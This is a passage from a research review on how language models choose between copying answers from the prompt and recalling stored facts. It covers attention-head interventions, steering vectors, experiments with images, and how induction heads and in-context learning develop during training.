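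They illustrate this with a two-layer transformer that has one head per layer and must both recall facts and continue repeated patterns. The first head records which token came before each position, as in the induction circuit. The second head does both jobs, because its weights can copy a token from the prompt and also map a subject to its stored answer. When a prompt calls for both, the model recalls the fact if

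$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

and copies otherwise. Here $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the token it could copy and to the subject, while $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it promotes the copied token and the stored answer. With $C_1 = 2$, $C_3 = 1$, $C_2 = 1$ and $C_4 = 2$, the two sides are about 7.4 and 5.4, so the model copies. Raising $C_4$ to 3 increases the right-hand side to about 8.2, and the model recalls.

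In this model, the second head both copies from the prompt and recalls stored facts, but it needs the first head to find the token to copy. Removing either head therefore stops the copying, which makes both look like context heads. If only the first head is removed, the second can still recall the stored answer, but removing both loses that answer as well.

Li and colleagues designed a method to avoid this problem, called JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"). It records the outputs of a few selected heads in a normal run, then adds scaled copies of those outputs, positive or negative, in a second run. They compared it with Jin and colleagues' pruning on six sets of factual questions. The table shows how often Gemma gave the true answer:

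| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | Persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Pruning | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

Pruning did better in Llama 2 7B. It reached 82.0% with one false sentence, almost the same as JuICE, but only 54.5% with the persuasive paragraph, compared with 83.0% for JuICE.

The last column shows that a model can copy a false answer from the prompt even when it can still recall the true one. The paragraph reduced Gemma's accuracy to almost zero, but changing a few attention heads recovered most of the true answers, so those facts were still accessible.

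### Steering between copying and recall

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to use a single vector to shift models toward either copying or recall. They built it from 7,642 data points covering 27 relations, using two kinds of sentence that mention the same false answer. For example, the correct answer to which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on is Antarctica, and the false one is "Americas". The relevant context states that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas, while the irrelevant context mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds. A model could copy "Americas" from either context, but only the relevant one gives it as an answer to the question.

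At a given layer and position, they averaged the residual stream over the irrelevant contexts and subtracted the average over the relevant ones. They then added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model answered new questions:

$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the stream towards its state in an irrelevant context, so it should favour recall, while a negative $\alpha$ should favour copying. The researchers tried adding the vector at the false answer in the context, at the subject, and at the last token of the prompt.

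The test questions came from PopQA and EntityQuestions, two collections of factual questions, and were filtered so that each model could produce both the memorised answer and the false one. The prompts for steering towards recall contained an authoritative false statement, which the models almost always copied. The prompts for steering towards copying contained a vague sentence that the models tended to ignore, such as one saying that official logs include an entry for the false answer.

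The best strengths were 30 for recall and −3 for copying. Strengths of ±1 had too little effect, while ±100 made the models' output collapse. The table gives the highest exact-match score in any layer, which is the percentage of replies identical to the intended answer, with the vector added at the false answer:

| Model | Recall, PopQA | Recall, EntityQuestions | Copying, PopQA | Copying, EntityQuestions |
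|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 53% | 34% | 38% |
| T5Gemma 2B | 74% | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 36% | 15% | 17% |

These figures come from the caption of the paper's results chart. The main text gives 42% instead of 53% for Gemma's recall and 54% instead of 46% for T5Gemma's copying. It also seems to describe the copying figures as the models' recall before steering, so the last two columns are less certain.

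Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Copying needed a vector only a tenth as strong, worked at all three positions and hardly affected fluency. Recall returned only when they added the vector at the false answer, and perplexity then rose sharply. Their conclusion doesn't rest on success rates, since exact-match scores are higher for recall in every row. Those scores aren't directly comparable, though, because a model that copies from the vague sentence has to give an answer that nothing in the sentence supports.

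In Gemma, across 1,434 questions, adding the vector at the false answer made later layers attend less to that word and more to the subject, and the memorised answer overtook the false one. The feed-forward layers seemed to contribute slightly more after this shift, but that effect was statistically weak. Adding the vector at the subject or the last token also reduced copying but didn't restore the memorised answer.

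### Two mechanisms or one biased decision

A single mechanism can produce a tenfold difference in the strength of the push needed to switch the model between copying and recall. Suppose the model calculates one score, copies when the score is above zero and recalls when it is below. If an authoritative statement sets the score at 25 and a vague sentence sets it at −2, a push of 30 is enough to reach recall in the first case and a push of 3 is enough to reach copying in the second, entirely because the scores start at different distances from zero.

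The prompts made such a bias likely because they instructed the models to copy the shortest exact answer from the context if it was there, and to use internal knowledge only if the answer was absent or unclear. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have shaped the boundary they measured. With the opposite instruction, recall might need a smaller push than copying.

A bias explains the effect of position less well. If every position contributed to one score, a strong enough push at the subject or the last token should also produce recall. Adding the vector at a strength of 30 may damage the representation of the false answer so badly that attention heads can no longer attend to it or copy it. The model would then recall the fact because there was nothing left to copy, without the vector activating recall. The drop in attention to the false answer is consistent with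 this explanation. Adding a random vector of the same length at the false answer would help test it.

How hard it is to induce recall also depends on the method. Yu and colleagues found it hard to promote memorised answers by scaling one attention head, but JuICE restored most of them even against a persuasive paragraph. So the asymmetry is better evidence about this steering vector than about recall in general. A model could use a single step to determine whether a sentence is relevant, and still use different later steps to copy or recall the answer.

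### One direction or two

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, represent the choice between the prompt and memory as a position along one direction in the residual stream. They fine-tuned a model to follow an instruction about which source to use, then compared prompts with the same passage and question but opposite instructions. Moving activations from one prompt to the other showed which layers carry the instruction. They then looked for a direction $u$ of length 1 that could change the answer by itself. The residual stream splits into

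$$h = (I - uu^\top)h + u\,(u \cdot h)$$

where the number $u \cdot h$ is the "knob" and the first term contains everything else. Changing this number steers the model towards one source or the other. In Llama 3.1 8B it worked on several datasets, including one on arithmetic, and it also worked in versions of the model without the fine-tuning. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B have a similar direction. Models that were better at following the instructions separated the two cases more widely along it.

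The method finds a direction that distinguishes two instructions. That direction may therefore represent what the prompt asks the model to do, which may not be what determines the answer when the prompt contains no instruction.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that one direction is too few because a passage can also agree with memory, add to it or be irrelevant. Suppose memory and the prompt each contribute 3 units to an answer in one case and 0.5 units in another. The difference is zero both times, so a single number for the balance can't distinguish strong agreement from two weak sources. They therefore use two perpendicular directions, $u_p$ for memory and $u_c$ for the prompt:

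$$h = (I - P)h + u_c\,(u_c \cdot h) + u_p\,(u_p \cdot h)$$

where $P$ projects onto the plane of the two directions. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, values along a single direction overlapped heavily for the different kinds of passage. Two directions accounted for nearly all of the variation.

Islam and colleagues then set the two values by hand to see whether the models would answer as they do when told to use one source or both. The answers matched 83% to 96% of the time. They also tested Llama on passages that it sometimes contradicts or embellishes. Lowering the memory value and raising the prompt value reduced the number of responses with unsupported content from 243 to 193 out of 450, as judged by a larger model. An earlier method reduced the number by 73, compared with 50 here. The results are some evidence that the directions have a causal role.

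The two accounts are compatible. When the prompt contradicts memory, the model has to choose one, and the difference between the two values in Islam and colleagues' account could represent that choice as a single number. When the prompt and memory agree, the separate values contain more information than their difference. Neither account shows whether the model has two mechanisms, because a single component could write to both directions, and several components could contribute to one.

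In Llama, answers lined up more with the prompt direction in datasets with many conflicts and more with the memory direction in datasets where the passage mostly agreed with memory. This suggests that a model may rely on recall more when a prompt correctly says "Warsaw" than its response to "Lima" would imply. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the conflicts came mainly from invented statements about encyclopedic facts, while the agreeing passages came from questions about common sense and everyday science.

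### Size, wording and unrelated text

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added questions about sports, authors, languages and companies. Across all the models, the memorised answer had an average probability of 0.30 for capitals, 0.58 for official languages and 0.07 for company headquarters.

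Larger models again tended to favour memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across all the questions. But larger models also recall more facts. On prompts without a conflict, GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any of the books, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, that isn't evidence that they favour the prompt over memory. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters answered at least 85% of those questions correctly when there was no conflict.

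The effect of a country's frequency was less general than Yu and colleagues' results suggested. It was clear in 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Those models may have been trained on so much text that they recall even rare capitals well. The measure of frequency could also be inaccurate, because Fouilhé and colleagues had to estimate it from other text.

Training after pretraining had no consistent effect on the probability of memorised answers. Averaged over all the questions, it lowered that probability by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3. In the Ministral-3 models, it raised the probability by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned versions and lowered it by 5.0 points in the reasoning-tuned versions.

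Wording could matter more than any of these factors. Replacing the usual question with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the probability of the memorised answer by as much as 95 points in Qwen3-14B, though the paper's abstract gives the largest change from wording as 80. A persuasive passage made the false answer more likely in every model. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8b gave the false capital from 29% to 93%, but lowered it by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral models. A result from one prompt template therefore can't establish whether a model tends to answer from memory or from the prompt.

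Despite these differences, the logit lens showed the memorised and false answers separating clearly only in the second half of every model. That timing may not be specific to conflicts with memory. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied prompts in which one example follows a different rule from the rest, so both rules came from the prompt. The models held information about both rules in their early and middle layers but became confident in an answer only in the late ones.

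### A document, an earlier answer and an instruction

Some studies find that models persist in giving their memorised answers, while others find that they readily accept a false passage. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these studies tested different situations. In the first, the model is given only a document and a question, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model has already stated its own answer, and how well it knows the fact matters most. In the third, the prompt tells the model which source to use.

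Jeripity Venkata tested five models through their public interfaces on 450 PopQA questions, using 100 questions for the instructions. The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer:

| Model | Document only | After its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
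| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five did so almost every time. The instruction therefore changed where most of Claude's, GPT-5.5's and Gemini's answers came from, with the same document and question. Gemini's deference in the second column can't mean that it is unable to use its memory.

The second column is harder to interpret because the model's earlier answer is part of the conversation. If the model repeats "Warsaw", it could be copying its own reply. But copying alone wouldn't explain why Claude switched to the false answer on 95% of obscure subjects and 72% of popular ones, or why Llama switched on 85% and 54%. For Gemini the difference was only 1.5 points. GPT-5.5 also switched more often when the user merely reported its earlier answer (98%) than when that answer appeared as its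 own turn in the conversation (84%).

Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so a model that accepted the document was often replacing a wrong answer or a guess. In the version where the user reported the earlier answer, Llama accepted the document on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. These experiments also can't show what happens inside the models.

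### Contradictions about pictures

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found evidence that a contradicting passage can interfere with recall itself. They gave models that read both text and images a false written statement, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question about the same subject, which was either named or shown in a picture. The benchmark has 37,970 such pairs about celebrities, buildings and artworks. The researchers kept only those where the model could recognise the subject and recall the fact when the prompt didn't contradict it.

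Models often gave the memorised answer more frequently when they saw a picture:

| Model | Question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Country of a building | 2% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Artist of a work | 4% | 52% |
| Ministral 3 8B | Artist of a work | 26% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Country of a building | 4% | 3% |

The gap varied widely across questions and models. It was small for birth years in every model, and Gemma 3 27B showed little gap on any question. Model size alone doesn't explain Gemma's result, because larger Qwen and Ministral models still had a gap.

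To find the cause, the researchers first removed feed-forward layers at the subject's position, five at a time. This moved the models strongly from the memorised answer towards the false one when the subject was pictured. The effect was much smaller when the subject was named, as if those layers were already contributing little.

The researchers then prevented the subject's position from attending to the false statement. For named subjects, the models moved sharply back towards the memorised answer. This could have happened because attention no longer brought in the false information, or because the feed-forward layers were recalling the fact again. To separate these explanations, the researchers kept attention blocked but restored the feed-forward layers' outputs from the original run, and most of the shift disappeared. Attention to the false statement must therefore have been suppressing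 recall in the feed-forward layers. For pictured subjects, blocking attention had little effect.

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the gap between pictured and named subjects to the model taking longer to identify a subject from a picture. By the time it can connect the picture with the false statement, the early feed-forward layers have already recalled the fact. If so, giving the model a processed version of the picture from the start should remove the gap. They tested this by taking the picture's representation from a late layer, in a run without the false statement, and inserting it at the first layer. The share of memorised answers fell almost to the level for named subjects.

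The models also gave fewer memorised answers when the prompt's false statement referred to its subject through a picture and the question showed the same picture. A different picture of the same subject worked less well, so the two representations may have to match closely before the models suppress the memorised answer. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap.

In these models, copying and recall interact before the model produces an answer. Attention to the prompt reduces what the feed-forward layers recall, so a model that answers "Tokyo" may never have fully recalled "Paris". This effect may not require a contradiction. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues in which models disregarded a memorised answer in over 60% of cases when the prompt contained a passage, even an irrelevant one. Repeating the attention-blocking experiment with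 true statements would show whether a prompt that correctly places the Eiffel Tower in Paris also suppresses the model's recall of that fact.

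## How the two abilities develop in training

To learn whether a model has to develop copying before recall, or recall before copying, researchers follow models through training or change the training so that copying becomes more or less useful. Tests on finished models can show that the two abilities share components, but not whether one has to come first.

### Stored and in-context patterns in small models

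Bietti and colleagues also tracked their two-layer transformer during training. It quickly learned how often characters follow one another in general, but the induction head, which looks up what followed a character earlier in the current sequence, formed more slowly. The second layer first learned to output the characters it attended to, and then learned where to attend. Finally, the first layer learned to record the previous character.

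Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which kinds of training data favour recall and which favour copying from the prompt in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each sequence shows the model eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth image to label. If every character keeps the same label throughout training, the model can memorise the labels, which they call in-weights learning. If the ninth character also appears among the eight examples, the model can copy its label from there.

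Two tests distinguish these strategies. In one, the model sees new characters with arbitrary labels and must use the examples. In the other, it sees familiar characters that are missing from the examples and must use its weights. In-context learning was stronger when the training data was "bursty", meaning that a character appeared several times in one sequence, and when labels changed meaning between sequences. Models that were better at one strategy tended to be worse at the other, but a model could learn both if a few characters were very common and many were rare. Ordinary text has similar properties, since a person's name may appear many times in one article and rarely elsewhere.

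A model can also lose the ability to learn from context, as Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, using a version of the task where either strategy could answer every training question. Accuracy on new characters rose early, then gradually declined as the models got better at answering from their weights.

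The strategy that replaces in-context learning may still involve copying. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) describe a later strategy that uses a memorised link between a character and its label to find that label in the prompt, and then copies it. The strategy fails if the label isn't in the prompt. It displaces ordinary in-context learning, but the two share some circuitry. In this setup, in-context learning could emerge quickly only if the other strategy was slowly developing too.

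If a language model worked this way, it might attend to "Warsaw" in a prompt because its weights link the word to Poland, and its answer would then depend on both memory and copying. These experiments used small models and artificial image tasks, so they show only that training can produce this combination.

### Why attention and feed-forward layers learn different things

Feed-forward layers tend to learn common associations, while attention learns to use the context. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) studied this difference by training small models on text where the next token sometimes depends on the prompt and sometimes is just a common continuation. They attribute the difference to noise in the gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights.

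As a simplified example, suppose "the" follows "in" 30% of the time. Otherwise, the next word is one of 100 equally common place names, and the prompt has already mentioned the right one. Each training example strengthens the link between a layer's input and the correct next word. If the feed-forward layer's input is the vector for "in", 1,000 examples strengthen its link to "the" 300 times, but its link to any one place name only 7 times. The layer therefore learns to predict "the".

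Early in training, an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the whole prompt. In a 50-token prompt, "in" makes up a fiftieth of what the head reads, so its link to "the" grows fifty times more slowly than in the feed-forward layer. Once the feed-forward layer predicts "the" at the right rate, little error remains for attention to correct. The model still makes errors on the place names, but the right name is always among the tokens the head reads. Training can therefore teach the head to copy by strengthening the link from each name to itself. Once the head can copy, attending more to the right name reduces the error, so the head then learns where to attend. Bietti and colleagues observed this order in the second layer.

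The common associations in this account are patterns such as "in the", rather than facts such as Poland's capital. These patterns can compete with facts. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti simplified the feed-forward weights of Pythia models, generic words such as "the" became less likely, which could help the models give more informative answers.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

Induction heads form within a short period early in a language model's training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* found that the loss drops sharply in the same period, and that the model becomes much better at predicting tokens late in a text than early ones. The study hypothesised that this phase change marks the start of in-context learning in general. If the phase change is necessary for abstractive tasks, a model that never goes through it should be bad at inferring from examples that the task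 is to name a capital.

The timing is weak evidence for this, because copying alone could produce both changes. In the training data that Şahin and colleagues used, 31.7% of tokens complete a token pair that appeared earlier in the same stretch of text. A model that learns to copy will suddenly predict many of these tokens better, even if it can't learn anything else from context.

Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear well before function-vector heads in training. Many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, which fall as their function-vector scores rise. They never saw a head change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction makes it easier for a model to learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

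If they are right, induction heads could be important during training even though removing them from a large finished model does little harm to few-shot accuracy. But observing that some function-vector heads begin as induction heads doesn't show that they have to. Induction may just be the most useful thing for those heads to do early in training. To test whether the induction stage is necessary, researchers have to prevent or weaken it.

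### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues did this with a method called Hapax, after *hapax legomena*, the term for words that occur only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but training ignores its errors on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. For tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the ignored positions are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j\}$$

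For example, if computer code contains "public static void" twice, training ignores "static" and "void" the second time, because each completes a pair that has appeared before. Şahin and colleagues explain that the first token of a repeated phrase still counts, because induction can't predict where the repetition will start.

A first attempt penalised the attention pattern of induction heads directly, but the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and continued to copy. Masking the loss, by contrast, removes the benefit of copying regardless of which components do the copying.

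The main experiment compared a normal model and a Hapax model, both with one billion parameters, trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens. A mask removed 13.2 billion of these tokens from the Hapax model's loss. To test copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24 and checked whether the model predicted the 25th. The Hapax model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. It isn't clear whether the 66% is a relative drop or a difference in percentage points. The normal model scored about 94% at step 5,000, and if it stayed near that level, the Hapax model finished at around 30% on either reading.

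Accuracy also fell on many extractive tasks, such as choosing the first of five words, where it dropped from 95.6% to 17.1%. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, while the Hapax model had only one such head, which developed gradually.

Abstractive accuracy hardly changed on average. The table shows the results for 34 tasks with five examples in each prompt, both with ordinary examples and with examples that never contain the correct answer:

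| Type of task | Normal | Hapax | Normal, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters (8 tasks) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

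With ordinary examples, the difference between the Hapax model and the normal model was statistically significant on 22 tasks, and the Hapax model did better on 13 of them. It named 42.3% of countries' capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the normal model. The Hapax model therefore acquired these abilities without the phase change. It also developed function-vector heads, and removing them reduced its accuracy, so these heads can develop without the usual burst of strong induction heads first.

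Şahin and colleagues also remeasured the improvement between early and late tokens that had suggested a general phase change, this time using only tokens that induction couldn't predict. The normal model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the Hapax model. This is good evidence that the original jump mostly reflected copying.

### Excluding the answer from the examples

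In the target-excluded test, where none of the examples contained the right answer, the normal model's average fell, as expected if it had partly been copying labels. The Hapax model's average rose from 19.5% to 22.1%. The two models differed significantly on 28 tasks, and the Hapax model did better on 26 of them. Both models began to improve on this test at about the same point in training.

The Hapax model's improvement is odd, because leaving the right answer out of the prompt shouldn't make a question easier. The model probably improved because the mask also teaches it to avoid repetition. At positions that still count toward the loss, the correct token has never followed the current token earlier in the text, so repeating an earlier continuation is always wrong.

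The model's behaviour is consistent with this. Its accuracy at continuing repeated natural text fell during training, which Şahin and colleagues also interpret as a growing incentive not to repeat. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six made the token to be copied less likely, compared with two in the normal model.

A model can pass the target-excluded test just by avoiding repetition. If a task has two labels and every example is labeled "positive", the answer must be "negative". A larger, 2.8-billion-parameter Hapax model classified the sentiment of 86.7% of texts correctly when the examples excluded the answer, but only 28.8% with ordinary examples. The low score with ordinary examples suggests that the model hadn't learned to judge sentiment.

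The gap between 22.1% and 15.1% therefore probably overstates how much better the Hapax model is at abstractive tasks. The translation tasks and the tasks on word forms and meanings give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer made almost no difference to them. The Hapax model was still ahead, by 1.8 points on translation and 9.5 points on word forms and meanings. A habit of avoiding earlier answers may have helped it here too, since another example's answer is usually wrong. But there is no sign that weaker copying made the model worse at these tasks.

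### Random masking, other seeds and larger models

The mask also leaves the model with fewer tokens to learn from. To check whether this explains the loss of copying, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of masked tokens in each stretch of text, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. The loss of copying therefore comes from which tokens they masked.

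This control ran for only 5,000 of the 19,900 steps because of its cost, so it provides little evidence about abstractive ability, which develops later. In two more pairs of runs, both kinds of model stayed below 3% on the target-excluded test until step 3,000.

Those additional runs used different random seeds from the main experiment, which had only one seed for each kind of training. They also used different hardware and a different number format, so they aren't exact repeats, but the pattern was similar. The two normal models had 8 and 9 heads with prefix-matching scores above 0.8, and the two Hapax models had 1 and 2. At 2.8 billion parameters, the Hapax model averaged 25.2% on abstractive tasks with ordinary examples, and the normal model averaged 23.0%.

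All of these models are small and have low accuracy on many tasks. The result may not extend to abilities that appear only in larger models or require more complex reasoning.

Hapax also weakens copying without eliminating it, so abstractive abilities might still need a small amount of induction. A stricter version masks pairs of similar tokens too, such as "National" with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and reduced random copying by 89%. Average abstractive accuracy fell to 10.9%, but accuracy on capitals was 29.1%, almost the same as for the normal model, and translation improved from 4.3% to 7.9%. The lower average could come from weaker copying or from masking more than half of the training data. The experiments therefore show that these abstractive abilities don't need the sudden phase change, but they don't rule out a need for some induction.

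### Adding text that rewards copying

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* reports the opposite intervention, adding text that rewards copying. The researchers inserted short snippets into ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens repeated once. Other versions reversed the order of the tokens in the second half or mixed both types of snippet. The chance of a snippet appearing before each ordinary passage started at 50% and fell steadily to zero during training. The models had 0.13, 0.5 or 1 billion parameters, and all models of the same size used the same amount of computation.

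Training with snippets didn't make the models consistently better at using examples. On standard benchmarks, the best one-billion-parameter model trained with snippets scored 24.3 on average, compared with 24.2 for ordinary training. On 19 small tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, which include both copying and transforming words, ordinary training was clearly better at that size.

Induction-head activity clearly increased only in the two smaller model sizes, although the paper summarises its result as a reliable increase. In those models, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers lower in the network than usual. At one billion parameters, ordinary training produced higher early peaks, and 12 of the selected heads had positive induction scores, compared with 6 in the best snippet-trained model.

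The authors then removed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the 19 tasks:

| Model size | Ordinary text | With repeated snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% |

The models trained on ordinary text depended more on induction heads than the snippet-trained models did. The paper suggests that extra copying practice creates redundant induction heads, so a model can lose some of them without much harm. This is plausible for the smaller models but fits less well at one billion parameters, where the snippet-trained model had fewer heads with positive scores than the ordinary one. The measurements are also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised its score by 17.0%.

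The ablation selected heads only by their induction scores, so some may also be function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion method addresses this problem. The snippets also replaced ordinary text, which may have weakened the models in other ways. At one billion parameters, the snippets raised perplexity on ordinary text from 14.1 to 14.9. Even so, the experiment shows that stronger induction heads don't necessarily make a model better at learning from examples.

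### Learning to recall facts from examples

A model may have learned a fact without being able to recall it when prompted with a list of examples. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) considers a prompt that pairs Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then ends with the Parthenon. To answer "Greece", the model has to infer from the pairs that the answer should be the country, not the year of construction, and then recall the country from its weights.

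A two-layer transformer was trained on artificial facts about 256 subjects, each with eight types of attribute. Every training text described one subject, like a short encyclopedia entry. Between the subject and each attribute were "grammar" tokens, whose patterns indicated which type of attribute came next. The model learned to recall the facts from this kind of text, but its accuracy was almost zero when it saw only pairs of subjects and attributes.

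Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on lists of pairs covering half of the subjects. It learned to answer questions in this format about the other half too. Fine-tuning also worked when the training lists had one to five grammar tokens between each subject and its attribute, even though the test lists had none. With so few grammar tokens, the model couldn't reliably identify the attribute type from them and had to infer it from the other examples.

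The facts about the held-out subjects must have come from pretraining, so fine-tuning taught the model a new way to access them. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, the model's internal states clustered more clearly by attribute type. Replacing one type's average state with another's shifted the answer towards the new type, much as a task vector does.

To explain the change, the researchers constructed a one-layer model without a feed-forward layer, similar to the one by Nichani and colleagues. A relation head again promotes every attribute of the requested type, but the subject head suppresses attributes that don't belong to the subject instead of promoting those that do. For a question about Poland's capital, the scores would be:

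| Candidate | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| złoty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mogadishu | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Somali shilling | 0 | −1 | −1 |

After pretraining, the relation head attends to a word that names the relation, such as "capital". Fine-tuning teaches it to attend to the answers in the examples and to promote other attributes of the same type. Its output matrix first learns to connect attributes of the same type, and then the head learns to attend to the answers. The subject head still uses the same stored facts, so its output matrix doesn't need to change. In trained models with one layer and three heads, the attention patterns and outputs closely matched this mechanism, though other random seeds can lead to a different one.

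The relation head in this construction can promote only attributes that appeared during fine-tuning, and this limitation matters for capitals. Many landmarks are in the same country, so "Greece" will probably appear even if the Parthenon doesn't. But if fine-tuning leaves out Poland, it also leaves out Warsaw, so the relation head won't promote Warsaw as an answer. Consistent with this, Vasudeva and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out subjects rose with the number of different attributes the model had seen in fine-tuning.

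Real language models can recall facts from examples without this kind of fine-tuning. GPT-2 Medium can name Poland's capital after the Somalia example, and the Hapax model can also name capitals. The artificial training text always described one subject at a time, whereas ordinary text contains lists and tables. *Parallel Structures in Pretraining Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) provides evidence that such repeated structures support in-context learning. The experiment with artificial facts therefore shows that, besides storing facts, a model needs some training that requires it to infer the relation from examples.

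### Models that reuse their layers

The way a model acquires its layers also affects how much it relies on context. Kapl and colleagues compared three language models that each apply 36 layers to their input. The first had three billion parameters and was trained with all 36 layers from the start. The second, a "grown" model, began with four layers and repeatedly duplicated four of its central layers, and the copies then trained separately. The third, a "looped" model, had 28 different layers but applied a block of eight of them twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

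The grown and looped models' predictions improved more over the course of a text than the ordinary model's, partly because they were worse on the earliest tokens. The grown model's loss fell below the ordinary model's after about 1,000 tokens, but the looped model's loss was still higher than the ordinary model's at the end of long texts. The grown model also scored about 7% higher on the GSM8K arithmetic problems when given eight worked examples.

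Duplicating layers copies the induction heads in them. Kapl and colleagues traced the twelve strongest induction heads in the finished grown model back through training. Ten of them came from two heads in the original four layers, and both were already strong induction heads before the model first grew. In the looped model, strong heads appeared at matching positions in both passes through the repeated block. Function-vector heads showed similar repetition but emerged later in training.

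The researchers used Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion method to test how much the models depended on each type of head. When they removed a larger share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot accuracy than the ordinary model, and more of their improvement between early and late tokens. In all three models, removing function-vector heads still reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads also affected prediction more later in the text, where there is more to copy.

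The experiments with handwritten characters suggest a possible reason for the greater reliance on context. When the models could either memorise labels or copy them, 12-layer grown and looped models kept more of their in-context ability than an ordinary 12-layer model, but answered less accurately from their weights. When labels changed in every sequence, which made memorising them useless, the grown and looped models learned to use the context sooner than the ordinary one.

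An ordinary four-layer model also learned to use the context sooner than the 12-layer one. When memorising was possible, it was about as accurate on both tests as the grown model, which had also started with four layers. The grown model's advantage may therefore come partly from starting small and keeping its early copying heads as it gains layers. Kapl and colleagues suggest that either copying early computations or applying them repeatedly could make in-context learning harder for memorisation to displace, but they don't test this explanation directly.
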